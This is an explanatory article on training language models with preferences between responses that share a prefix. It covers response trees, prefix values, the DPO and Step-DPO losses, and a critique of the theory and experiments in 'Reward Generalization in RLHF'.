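# Preference training on language model responses that share a prefix

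## What are shared-prefix responses, and how is a model trained on preferences between them?

Preference training adjusts a language model using judgements about which of its responses are better. Usually, a person or another model reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one. Training then makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the other. Shared-prefix responses are answers that begin with the same text and then differ. A developer can produce them by stopping the model partway through an answer and sampling several endings. Much of the work on them concerns mathematics and tool-calling tasks, where a response has many steps and one bad step can ruin it.

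This kind of training comes late in a model's development. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), gives the usual order: pretraining on trillions of tokens of text, then supervised fine-tuning on curated pairs of instructions and responses, then training on feedback. The feedback may be human preferences or the result of an automatic check, such as whether a final answer matches the known one or a program passes its tests. Automatic checks can also supply preferences, because a correct response ranks above an incorrect one.

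### Text as a sequence of tokens

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything produced so far. One token is drawn and appended, and the process repeats. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$, the probability of the whole response under a model $\pi$ is therefore a product, and its logarithm is a sum:

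$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. The sum can be cut anywhere. If $u$ is the prefix (the opening part of the response) and $v$ is the continuation (the text that follows it), then

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \log \pi(u \mid x) + \log \pi(v \mid x, u)$$

Suppose a model produces a first step with probability 0.5 and then an ending with probability 0.2. The full response has probability 0.1, and its natural log-probability is the sum of −0.69 for the first step and −1.61 for the ending, or −2.30. Another response with the same first step has the same −0.69 in its sum.

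What a language model does next depends only on the text so far, so anyone can return to the middle of a response by feeding the partial text back in. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) built a training method on this property in *VinePPO*. They point out that the property is rare in ordinary reinforcement learning, where most environments allow a restart only from the beginning.

### How responses form a tree

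A response tree stores a set of responses so that each shared prefix appears once. The prompt is the root, every path from the root to a leaf is one full response, and the place where two responses first differ is a branch point. Many methods branch only at the end of a step, such as one line of reasoning or one tool call.

Such trees can also be built without deliberate branching, because answers sampled independently from the same prompt often open with the same words. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (Tran, Yao and Yu, 2025) converts each ordinary batch of answers into a prefix tree after sampling. *LEAF* (2026), a method for language models that handle speech, does the same by picking a limited number of token positions and grouping the responses whose text is identical up to each position. Neither method has to generate anything beyond the original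 batch.

A shared prefix must match token for token, so two answers that express the same idea in different words share a prefix only up to the first token where they differ. *TPO* (Liao, Chu and Wang, 2024), which presents a method for training on whole trees, distinguishes "content sharing", where two responses go through the same steps before they branch, from "action sharing", where the steps are worded differently but amount to the same move. Only content sharing gives a shared prefix in this strict sense. By 2026, trees were also being used for agents that act over many turns. *TreeHCA* (2026) describes several such systems, which compare continuations from a common history and reuse the earlier interaction instead of running it again.

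Suppose a prompt asks for the area of a rectangle with perimeter 20 and one side of length 4. The model writes two different first steps, A and B, and completes each one twice. A checker gives each completion a reward of 1 if its final number is 24, the correct answer, and 0 otherwise.

| Response | First step | Completion | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A: "Half the perimeter is 10, so the other side is 6." | "Multiplying the sides gives 24." | 1 |
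| A2 | A: "Half the perimeter is 10, so the other side is 6." | "Adding the sides gives 10." | 0 |
| B1 | B: "Subtracting 4 from 20 leaves 16 for the other side." | "Multiplying the sides gives 64." | 0 |
| B2 | B: "Subtracting 4 from 20 leaves 16 for the other side." | "Adding the sides gives 20." | 0 |

A reader can see that step A is sound and that A2 goes wrong afterwards, but the checker outputs only four numbers, one per leaf.

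### The value of a prefix

The four rewards do, however, allow an estimate of how promising each first step is. The value of a prefix is the average final reward of the responses that a given model produces from it. For a prefix $u$ and a reward function $R$ this is

$$V_\pi(x, u) = \mathbb{E}_{v \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, u)}\, R(x, u, v)$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over continuations $v$ sampled from the model. Nobody can compute this average exactly, since the number of possible continuations is enormous. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimate it by sampling $K$ completions (rollouts) from the prefix and taking the mean of their rewards, while Tran and colleagues average over whichever responses in the batch happen to pass through the prefix. In the example, A has one success in two completions and so a value of 0.5. B has a value of 0, and the root, with one success in four, has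 0.25.

These numbers are rough estimates. If a prefix has a true value of one half, two completions from it will both fail a quarter of the time, so the 0 for B is weak evidence that completions from B always fail. More rollouts reduce the noise but require more generation. The root's 0.25 also weights A and B equally; for a model that chose A nine times in ten, the average would be about 0.45. The value depends on the model as well as the text, since a stronger model might succeed from A every time, or notice the slip in B and recover.

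*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), an early system for scoring reasoning steps without human labels, used the same idea and defined a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer. A separate model completed each partial solution eight times, and the paper considered two ways of summarising the results. The soft estimate is the share of completions that reach the correct answer, which is the prefix value of that separate model. The hard estimate is 1 if any completion succeeds and 0 otherwise. In the rectangle example, A scores 0.5 on the soft estimate and 1 on the hard one, and B scores 0 on both. The hard estimate discards information, because the root also scores 1 and step A no longer appears to improve on it. Wang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that both estimates check only the answer, so they count a solution as a success even if it reaches the right answer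 through incorrect reasoning.

In practice, few steps matter much to the outcome. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated the chance of success before and after each step on a sample of competition mathematics problems, and found that most steps left it about the same. In one response they show, a single step decided the outcome, and the model always finished correctly after it.

### Turning preferences into a loss

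Values and rewards are numbers, whereas a preference is only a verdict that one response beats another. To train on verdicts one needs an assumption about how they arise, and the common choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward $r(x, y)$, and that the chance of a judge preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x, y_1)}}{e^{r(x, y_1)} + e^{r(x, y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

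where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a chance of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Only the difference counts. Anything that adds the same amount to both rewards leaves the preference unchanged.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older method, uses this model to fit a separate reward model to the verdicts, and then trains the language model to earn a high reward without drifting far from its starting point. With the usual training algorithm this means holding four models in memory at once, as Wang, Ramnath and colleagues note. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the reward model. For the objective "maximise reward, minus a penalty for drifting", the best possible model has a known form:

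$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting point, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ is a normalising sum over all possible responses. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The sum $Z(x)$ is too expensive to estimate in practice, but it depends on the prompt alone, so it drops out of the difference between two responses. What remains contains only probabilities that a language model can supply. Putting them into the Bradley–Terry formula, and asking for the model that makes the observed verdicts most likely, yields the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO):

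$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}} \log \sigma\big( \hat r_\theta(x, y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x, y_l) \big)$$

In this formula $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of comparisons over which the average runs, $y_w$ is the preferred ("winning") response to the prompt $x$, $y_l$ is the rejected ("losing") one, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with parameters $\theta$. Each of the two terms in the bracket is an implicit reward, the scaled logarithm of how much more probable a response has become since training began:

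$$\hat r_\theta(x, y) = \beta \big[ \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \big]$$

The implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one is the margin.

At the start, the trained model equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred response while halving that of the rejected one, the margin rises to 0.14 and the loss falls to about 0.63. Each update raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})$, so pairs that the model still orders wrongly get the largest weights. Because the loss depends only on the margin, it can fall even while both responses become less probable, provided the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor.

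In a follow-up, *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) derived the same loss token by token. Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so the implicit reward is also a sum of per-token terms. The derivation requires both responses to start from the same state, which is normally the prompt but can equally be the prompt plus a prefix. Step-level DPO therefore replaces the prompt $x$ with $(x, u)$, where $u$ is the shared prefix, and compares only what comes next instead of full answers. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) uses training data consisting of a context, a preferred next step and a rejected next step, with new pairs sampled from the current model at each iteration. Even in whole-response DPO, a prefix common to both answers adds the same amount to both implicit rewards and cancels from the margin.

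### Three kinds of judgement

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) classifies feedback by whether it scores one response, compares two or ranks a list, and separately by the size of the unit judged, from single tokens to whole turns of a conversation. When responses share a prefix, what a model can learn from a judgement also depends on where the responses branch.

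The simplest judgement is a rating of one full response. A2 gets a 0. An outcome reward of this kind arrives only at the last token, and it contains no information about which of A2's two steps was at fault. (A process reward, which scores the end of each step, would contain some, but someone or something has to produce those scores.)

A preference between siblings, such as A1 over A2, is a narrower comparison. Both share the prompt and the first step, so whatever separated success from failure must come after the branch point. *Branch2Skill* (2026), a system that extracts reusable lessons from reasoning trees, relies on this property because independently sampled responses may already differ at several earlier steps. Siblings can also be unfinished responses. For example, A and B both continue the prompt, and A can be preferred because its value is 0.5 and B's is 0. Search methods produce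 many such comparisons.

A1 and B1 are full responses that differ from the first step onward. The preference for A1 is correct, but it doesn't show whether the first step or the second made A1 better. *Shared Prefixes, Better Credit* (2026) raises the same objection in a related setting, choosing which operation a system of several models should run next. It argues that ranking complete runs mixes the effects of all the choices in each run, so it ranks candidate operations that follow an identical prefix.

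The four leaves of the rectangle tree make six pairs. A1 beats each of the other three responses, and the remaining three pairs are ties because both responses have a reward of 0. One of those ties is between A2 and B2, although A2 contains a correct step and B2 contains none. Liao and colleagues object to binary preferences because labeling responses only as correct or incorrect ignores differences in how much of the reasoning in failed responses is right.

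### The problem of the shared step

A2 failed, but it shares its first step, A, with the only successful response, so it is unclear how training should change the probability of A. This is an example of the credit assignment problem in reinforcement learning, which is to work out which actions in a long series earned a reward that arrives at the end. Kazemnejad and colleagues criticize DPO and several popular reinforcement learning methods for sidestepping this problem by treating all tokens of a response equally. Training that lowers the probability of A2 evenly across its tokens also lowers the probability of A, and A is on the only path in the tree to the correct answer. Liu and colleagues describe the same problem in conversations of several turns, where the loss may treat correct turns inside a rejected sample as mistakes.

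Early evidence suggests that a model can learn finer distinctions from labels on whole responses. In their 2024 paper, Rafailov and colleagues used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. They then planted two errors in a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changing the salary from 38k to 250k and the position from entry-level to management. The implicit reward per token differed at the planted errors and stayed at comparable levels elsewhere. This is a qualitative result on short summaries, and they called for larger studies. It also concerns how a model scores text after training, rather than how training affects a sound first step.

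The same four rewards support three different conclusions about step A, depending on which responses the training method compares and how much of the tree it takes into account. If it considers only A2, which failed, A should become less probable. If it compares A1 with A2, there is no reason to change A's probability, because both responses contain A. If it compares A with B, whose completions all failed, A should become more probable.

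## What does a judgement on one response reveal about others that begin the same way?

A rating of A1 is also partial evidence about A2, because both responses contain step A. The strength of that evidence depends on how much of the final reward the first step settles. A small model makes this precise. It is an illustration, and real rewards need not behave this way. Suppose that the reward of a response with prefix $u$ and continuation $v$ is

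$$R(u, v) = \mu + P_u + C_{u,v}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average reward over all responses to the prompt, $P_u$ is the amount that the prefix adds, and $C_{u,v}$ is the amount that this particular continuation adds. Both parts average zero, and each continuation part is independent of the prefix part and of every other continuation part. Two siblings have the same $P_u$ and different continuation parts. The covariance of their rewards is therefore $\mathrm{var}(P)$, and their correlation is

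$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{var}(P)}{\mathrm{var}(P) + \mathrm{var}(C)}$$

Responses with different prefixes have a correlation of zero.

If the two variances are equal, $\rho$ is one half. Suppose a rating puts A1 one unit above average. In the best linear estimate, half a unit comes from step A and half from what came after it, so the estimate for A2 rises by half a unit, while those for B1 and B2 don't change. A2's reward remains quite uncertain, however. If each part has a variance of 1, rating A1 reduces the variance of A2's reward from 2 to 1.5.

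Rating more siblings improves the estimate of $P_u$. The best estimate from $k$ rated siblings is their average distance from $\mu$, multiplied by $k\,\mathrm{var}(P) / (k\,\mathrm{var}(P) + \mathrm{var}(C))$. With equal variances, that multiplier is one half for one sibling, two thirds for two and four fifths for four. Methods that estimate a prefix's value from many rollouts rely on the same averaging.

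The formula for the correlation holds under weaker assumptions than the model's. For any reward, $P_u$ can stand for the prefix value minus the overall average, and $C_{u,v}$ for the remainder. As long as the language model samples the two continuations independently, the correlation between siblings is the share of the total variance that lies between prefixes. Suppose a checker outputs 0 or 1, and there are two equally common kinds of first step, after which the language model succeeds 90% or 10% of the time. The correlation is 0.64, and after one completion succeeds, the expected success rate of another with the same first step rises from 50% to 82%. If the two rates are 60% and 40%, the correlation is only 0.04, and the expected rate rises to 52%.

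Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps in a mathematical solution barely change the chance of success. A judgement on one response carries over strongly to others that begin the same way only if their shared text includes a step that did change that chance, so the carry-over is probably often weak.

### What cancels in a comparison

Because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, the prefix part drops out when siblings are compared, but not when the responses have different first steps:

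$$R(A1) - R(A2) = C_{A1} - C_{A2}$$

$$R(A1) - R(B1) = (P_A - P_B) + (C_{A1} - C_{B1})$$

$P_A$ cancels out in the sibling comparison, so the result is no evidence about how good step A is. Comparing A1 with B1 does provide some evidence about this. If the variances are equal and A1 leads by two units, we estimate that step A is one unit better than step B and that A1's ending is one unit better than B1's. A2 should therefore beat B2 by one unit, although nobody has looked at either of them.

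*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, notes that comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so the raw score of a reward model trained on them isn't an absolute measure of value. It recommends evaluating such a model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and its effect on later training.

Suppose a dataset compares A1 with A2, which share first step A, and B1 with B2, which share first step B, but never compares a response under A with one under B. Adding ten to the scores of both A responses would not change any of the predicted verdicts in that dataset. The data therefore cannot determine which first step is better, however many sibling pairs it contains. A reward model trained on it will still score each response, but the gap between the A scores and the B scores will come from what the model learned elsewhere. Even one comparison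 of A1 with B2 would constrain the gap somewhat.

Verdicts from an automatic check are an exception. If A1 beats A2 because the checker gave them 1 and 0, then at least one completion of step A succeeds and at least one fails, which is information about the value of A. But this information comes from the rewards behind the verdict, and a loss that depends only on the margin does not use it.

### A graph of comparisons

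A dataset can compare only a tiny fraction of the possible responses to a prompt, so a reward model has to infer the rest from those comparisons and from similarities between texts. In *Reward Generalization in RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) built a theory of how the dataset's structure affects that inference. They fix one prompt and treat every possible response as a node in a graph, which they call an induced Bayesian network.

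The graph has two kinds of edge. A preference edge joins two responses that a labeller has compared. An inductive-bias edge joins two responses whose rewards are correlated before any labelling, because the pretrained model represents them as similar. More exactly, this edge exists if the mutual information between the two responses' scores, taken over all the reward functions that fine-tuning could produce, is above a fixed threshold.

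Each edge has a variance, which measures how uncertain the reward at one end is when the reward at the other end is known. An inference path is a sequence of edges from one response to another, and under the theory's assumptions the variances along it add up. Suppose a labeller has compared A1 with B1, and an inductive-bias edge joins B1 to B2. If the comparison has a variance of 3 and the inductive-bias edge has a variance of 1, the path from A1 through B1 to B2 gives an estimate of the reward gap between A1 and B2 with a variance of 4. The inference distance between two responses is the lowest variance of any path between them. Qiu and colleagues judge a dataset by the average inference distance between random pairs of responses, and lower is better.

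They also use a structural function, $\mathcal{F}(M)$, which measures how varied the possible responses are. All responses are divided into $M$ groups, each between half and twice the average size. Each group has an average inference distance, computed within the group using only similarity edges. $\mathcal{F}(M)$ is the largest of these averages under the division that makes that largest average as small as possible. With a single group, it is the average distance over the whole space, written $I$.

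If every response is directly similar to every other, dividing them hardly helps and $\mathcal{F}$ stays about constant. If they form a long line in which each response resembles only its neighbours, $\mathcal{F}$ falls in proportion to $1/M$. Qiu and colleagues interpret a fast fall as a sign that the task is diverse and complex. In the most diverse case they consider, $\mathcal{F}$ follows a power law, $\mathcal{F}(M) \sim I \cdot M^{-\alpha}$, and the advantage they find for trees applies when $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1.

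### Trees against independent responses

The theory compares what Qiu and colleagues call chain-based and tree-based datasets. In a chain-based dataset, the model generates every response independently, which is the usual practice. In a tree-based dataset, the responses are the leaves of a tree of shared prefixes. In both cases, response pairs are drawn uniformly at random from the whole pool.

A tree-based dataset in this sense is therefore very different from a collection of sibling pairs. The tree in the proof has $B$ large branches with $B$ leaves each, so two random leaves come from the same branch only about once in $B$ draws. Nearly all comparisons are therefore between branches, of the A-against-B type. The proof relies on these to connect the whole tree, and it requires at least $3B \log B$ comparisons to make that very likely.

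For a dataset of $n$ comparisons and a power-law structural function, the theorem gives these bounds on the average inference distance, up to constant factors:

| Variance of the similarity paths | Independent responses | Tree | Layout with the lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays above a constant | $\dfrac{I (\log n)^{1+\alpha}}{n^{\alpha} \log\log n}$ | $\dfrac{I (\log n)^{2\alpha}}{n^{\alpha}}$ | Tree, by a factor of $\dfrac{(\log n)^{1-\alpha}}{\log\log n}$ |
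| Approaches zero | $\dfrac{I^{2/(2+\alpha)}}{n^{\alpha/(2+\alpha)}}$ | $\dfrac{I^{2/(2+\alpha)} (\log n)^{2\alpha/(2+\alpha)}}{n^{\alpha/(2+\alpha)}}$ | Independent, by a factor of $(\log n)^{2\alpha/(2+\alpha)}$ |

The two layouts have the same bounds when the structural function falls more slowly than a power law. Qiu and colleagues associate large variance with limited preference data, and conclude that trees are better suited to learning from few comparisons in highly diverse contexts.

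The proof shows where the two factors come from. When data is scarce, labellers have never compared most groups of responses directly, so a path between two responses has to pass through several groups. It enters each group by one comparison, crosses it along similarity edges, and leaves by another comparison. With independent responses, every crossing is long, and the number of crossings grows roughly as $\log n / \log\log n$. In a tree, the path enters and exits each branch at responses that share a prefix. The theory assumes these responses are close together, so the crossings are short. The only long stretches along similarity edges are at the two ends of the path, between an arbitrary response and the nearest branch.

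A tree has worse coverage because its branches start at random places and may miss some regions. The groups therefore have to be somewhat larger before each is likely to contain a branch. When data is plentiful, there are many direct comparisons between any two groups, so a path between them needs no intermediate stops. The tree then loses its advantage in crossing between groups, but its coverage is still worse.

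Both factors grow very slowly. For 20,000 comparisons and $\alpha = 0.5$, the formulas give a factor of about 1.4 in favour of trees in the first row of the table and about 2.5 in favour of independent responses in the second. The improvement of up to $\log n / \log\log n$ given in the abstract applies when $\alpha$ is close to zero, and is about 4.3 at the same size. For $\alpha = 0.9$, the factor meant to favour trees is about 0.55, and it stays below 1 until $n$ is far larger than any dataset anyone could collect. These numbers aren't predictions, because the theorem leaves out constant factors, but they suggest that a result about very large $n$ is a weak guide at practical sizes.

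A more basic difficulty is that every entry in the table is an upper bound. The proof constructs one path and calculates its variance, but either layout might contain better paths. Qiu and colleagues write that one layout outperforms the other, but a smaller upper bound for trees does not prove that their uncertainty is lower.

### The assumptions behind the theorem

The graph simplifies how a reward model works. Qiu and colleagues treat a fully trained reward model as roughly equivalent to an ideal reasoner over the graph, arguing that training pushes it to satisfy all the comparisons at once. They assume that labellers report how strongly they prefer one response to another, with logistic noise, whereas many datasets record only which response won. They acknowledge that using only the evidence from the best path between two responses is an approximation. They also assume that the space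 of responses is far larger than the dataset, and that similarity alone is a much poorer guide to a typical pair than a direct comparison.

For shared prefixes, the theory's most important assumption about the tree is that a shared prefix makes rewards similar. Leaves in the same large branch are treated as closely similar and leaves in different branches as entirely dissimilar. In the prefix-plus-continuation model, this means $\rho$ is high within a branch and zero outside it. Qiu and colleagues note that similarity actually fades gradually as the common prefix gets shorter.

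This assumption can fail, as the rectangle problem shows. A2's first step is correct, but it then makes one mistake and gets a reward of 0, while A1 gets 1. The assumption is probably safer for qualities that the opening usually settles, such as whether an answer agrees to a harmful request, than for calculations, where a mistake in any line can make the result wrong.

If the assumptions hold, the choice of layout affects only how fast the reward model learns. With either layout, the model's reward differences converge to those of an idealised human judge as the number of comparisons grows.

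### Experiments with reward models

Qiu and colleagues also trained reward models on both kinds of data for three tasks. The datasets were HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations for training helpful and harmless assistants; GSM8K, which contains about 8,500 elementary mathematics problems; and DialogSum, which contains 13,460 dialogues with summaries. For conversation they used Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model from Stanford with 7 billion parameters. For the other two tasks they fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA2-7B, which is the same size, on the relevant dataset.

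To build a tree, they let the model write a set number of clauses, branched the response into two continuations, and repeated this to a maximum depth of three, which gives up to eight answers per prompt. The baseline used answers sampled independently. They collected roughly 20,000 pairs of each kind for each task, and OpenAI's GPT-4 chose the better response in each pair. When two responses shared a prefix, GPT-4 received the prompt and prefix as context so that it would focus on the rest. In one example, two answers to a request for a strawberry smoothie recipe share the list of ingredients but give different directions, and GPT-4 preferred the shorter directions.

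A reward model was trained on each set of verdicts. The language model was then trained to score highly on that reward model, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Finally, GPT-4 compared the answers that the resulting models gave to new prompts. "Starting model" in the table means the language model before PPO.

| Task | Independent beats starting model | Tree beats starting model | Tree beats independent |
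|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 72% | 78% | 74% |
| GSM8K | 57% | 65% | 63% |
| DialogSum | 58% | 66% | 58% |
| Average | 62% | 70% | 65% |

GPT-4 supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts, so some of the tree's lead could come from a closer fit to GPT-4's judgements. The mathematics task has a more objective measure, the share of GSM8K test problems answered correctly. The starting model scored 36%, the model trained with the independent-response reward model 43%, and the model trained with the tree-based one 51%. The tree's advantage doesn't come from a higher proportion of correct answers in its pool, since the independent pool's proportion was slightly higher.

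Qiu and colleagues attribute the gain in mathematics to a more accurate evaluation of the problem-solving process. Their only direct evidence is two word problems on which the model's reasoning improved between the first and third passes through the training data, and the same improvement could happen with many other reward models.

A separate experiment tested how well the reward models could pick the best of many answers. Alpaca-7B produced $N$ answers to each training prompt, with $N$ ranging from 4 to 512. Further fine-tuning used only the answer to each prompt that the reward model scored highest. As $N$ grew, the win rate against the starting model kept rising with the tree-based reward model but barely changed with the independent-response reward model. Choosing well among hundreds of answers requires finer distinctions than choosing among four, so this result fits the idea that comparisons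 within a tree help a reward model detect small differences.

The same set-up tested whether unfinished responses make useful training pairs. One dataset contained only pairs of complete responses. In another, half the pairs had two complete responses, a quarter had one complete and one unfinished, and a quarter had two unfinished. A third dataset had equal numbers of each type. The reward model trained only on complete responses gave the best results.

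This is some evidence against asking a labeller to judge two partial answers. It isn't conclusive, because both mixed datasets included comparisons of finished with unfinished text, and a labeller may prefer the finished response just because it is finished. The ablation also used general conversation, where nobody can score a partial answer by completing it several times and counting the successes, as is possible with the rectangle problem.

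### What the experiments cannot separate

The tree-based and independent datasets differed both in layout and in what GPT-4 was given to label. In the tree-based dataset, it was given shared prefixes separately as context, which may have made its labels more reliable by focusing it on the relevant sentences. It also had less text to compare. By the paper's measure of length, tree responses averaged 237 without their shared prefixes, while responses in the independent pairs averaged 301. If a labeller makes fewer mistakes on shorter passages, the tree-based reward model would have had an advantage even without the benefit the theory describes.

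The independent answers and the trees were also sampled at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. The independent answers used a temperature of 1.2 throughout, while the trees began at 1.4 and became less random with depth. The procedure also adjusted the temperature within the tree to make siblings more distinct. The tree pool was therefore designed to have more varied openings and less random endings, and either property could have improved the reward model.

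The tree pairs also had little text in common. The tree responses had an average length of 274 including the shared prefixes, so the prefix made up only about 14% of a typical response. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe a tree-based pair as any two leaves of a response tree in the peer-reviewed version of *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, which explains the low figure. In a full binary tree with eight leaves that splits first at the prompt, four out of every seven possible pairs share no text. The experiment therefore mainly tests comparisons across branches, and it provides little evidence about training on siblings alone, which is what step-level DPO does.

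Further experiments could isolate these causes. GPT-4 could relabel the same tree pairs, this time comparing two full responses that include the shared prefix. Any drop in quality would measure how much the labelling format contributes. Researchers could also sample both pools at the same temperature, or train one reward model on close siblings and another on pairs from different branches of the same trees. If the prefix-plus-continuation model is roughly right, the reward model trained on siblings should rank endings well and first steps poorly.

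The theory is also only loosely linked to the experiments. The prediction in favour of trees depends on a task's structural function and on whether the variance is large or vanishing. Qiu and colleagues suggest that experiments could determine the structure of the graph, but leave that to future work. Their results therefore don't show whether conversation or mathematics meets the conditions that favour trees.

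The experiments did not test the other half of the theorem, in which independent responses do better. The reward model improved at each size as the tree-based dataset grew from 21,000 to 85,000 comparisons, but the paper reports no matching series for independent responses. Such a series would show whether the tree's lead shrinks or reverses with more data, as the theorem implies it eventually should.

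Qiu and colleagues also argue that their theory applies to DPO, because DPO solves the same optimisation problem. Their comparison with DPO doesn't settle this. On GSM8K, a DPO model reached 41% accuracy and PPO with the tree-based reward model reached 51%, but the two systems used different training algorithms, so the gap doesn't show how much the tree contributed.

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that reward models generalise badly because training widens the gap between the chosen and rejected responses while overlooking their shared prompt. Such a model may then misjudge combinations of prompt and response unlike those it was trained on. The study concerned prompts and didn't test tree-based data. But when a labeller compares siblings, the shared prefix is in the same position as the prompt, since it comes before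 both responses and can't explain why one was preferred. A reward model trained only on siblings could plausibly neglect the prefix in the same way, and comparisons across branches would be the natural remedy.

Ordinary chat use might supply both kinds of comparison. Qiu and colleagues note that many chat interfaces let users edit an earlier message, which starts a new branch of the conversation and keeps the old one. They propose collecting preferences between any two points in the resulting tree, although they have not yet extended their method to multi-turn conversations. Two replies to the same message would make a sibling pair. But replies to the original and edited versions of a message answer different requests, so a preference between them reflects the change in the request as well as the quality of the replies.

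## How are preference pairs built around the first mistake in a response?

The simplest way to get a sibling pair is to find the first wrong step in a solution and have the model write that step again. Everything before the mistake becomes the shared prefix, the wrong step becomes the rejected continuation, and a correct replacement becomes the preferred one. In the rectangle example, a developer would keep step A from the failed response A2, sample new second steps, and prefer "Multiplying the sides gives 24" to "Adding the sides gives 10".

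### The step-level loss

Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, gave this method its best-known form. Suppose the first mistake in a solution is at step $k$. The correct steps before it form the prefix $u$, which joins the prompt $x$, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}} \log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_w \mid x, u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_w \mid x, u)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_l \mid x, u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_l \mid x, u)} \right)$$

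Here $s_w$ is a correct version of step $k$ and $s_l$ is the wrong one. Both are single steps, so the loss doesn't include anything the model wrote after step $k$.

A shared prefix cancels from the margin, so DPO on two full responses that share a prefix has exactly the same loss as DPO on their continuations. Step-DPO differs from ordinary practice in its choice of pairs and in stopping the comparison at the end of one step. *Full-Step-DPO* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes Step-DPO as closer to a method of constructing data than to a new loss.

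Ordinary DPO usually compares whole responses sampled independently, so the preferred solution may not contain the correct opening steps of the wrong one. Those steps then don't cancel in the loss, and training penalizes them along with the error. Lai and colleagues attribute DPO's small gains on long mathematical problems to this penalty, since the first error in such problems often appears midway through a solution.

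### The Step-DPO pipeline

To collect errors, Lai and colleagues first give the model problems with known answers and start each response with "Let's think step by step. Step 1:", so that the model writes numbered steps. They keep the solutions whose final answer is wrong.

Next, a person or GPT-4 checks each of these solutions from the top and stops at the first wrong step. That step becomes $s_l$, and the steps before it become the prefix. The model then receives the problem and the prefix and writes several new continuations.

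The developer then picks a correct step from these continuations. Most of the faulty ones can be filtered out by keeping only continuations that reach the known answer, since these probably began with a correct step. A few will reach it through a faulty step, so a careful developer would also check the step itself. In *Step-Controlled DPO*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) read 87 solutions with correct final answers and found errors in 2 of the 369 steps.

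The finished dataset has about 10,000 entries, each with a problem, a prefix, a preferred step and a rejected step. Lai and colleagues report that fewer than 500 training updates on this data raised the accuracy of models with over 70 billion parameters by nearly 3 percentage points on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Their best model, trained from Alibaba's Qwen2-72B-Instruct, scored 70.8% on MATH and 94.0% on GSM8K, which were strong results for mid-2024.

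They also found that the model learned more from preferred steps it had written itself than from steps written by people or GPT-4. They attribute this to outside text being out of distribution, meaning unlike what the model would produce. The model may be able to tell the two steps in such a pair apart by style, which would lower the loss without teaching the model much about the mistake.

### How much Step-DPO gains over whole-response DPO

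Xu and colleagues later tested the method on four smaller models. They used the Step-DPO versions of two models that Lai and colleagues had released, and trained the other two with the released code and data. Each cell shows percent accuracy on MATH, then GSM8K.

| Starting model | Before | Whole-response DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2 / 77.7 | 24.8 / 70.7 | 28.9 / 79.6 | 30.5 / 81.4 |
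| Llama-3-8B-SFT | 32.6 / 78.5 | 23.4 / 62.3 | 31.8 / 80.1 | 35.0 / 82.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT (7B) | 51.7 / 86.4 | 51.7 / 87.3 | 52.9 / 86.6 | 53.2 / 87.9 |
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 53.9 / 88.3 | 20.0 / 27.3 | 54.9 / 88.4 | 55.4 / 89.3 |

Step-DPO beat whole-response DPO in seven of the eight comparisons, but it usually improved on the starting model by only about one point. It did worse on two harder test sets, one of undergraduate science problems and one from the Chinese college entrance exam. When the four models were tested on both sets, accuracy fell in five of the eight results and rose in two.

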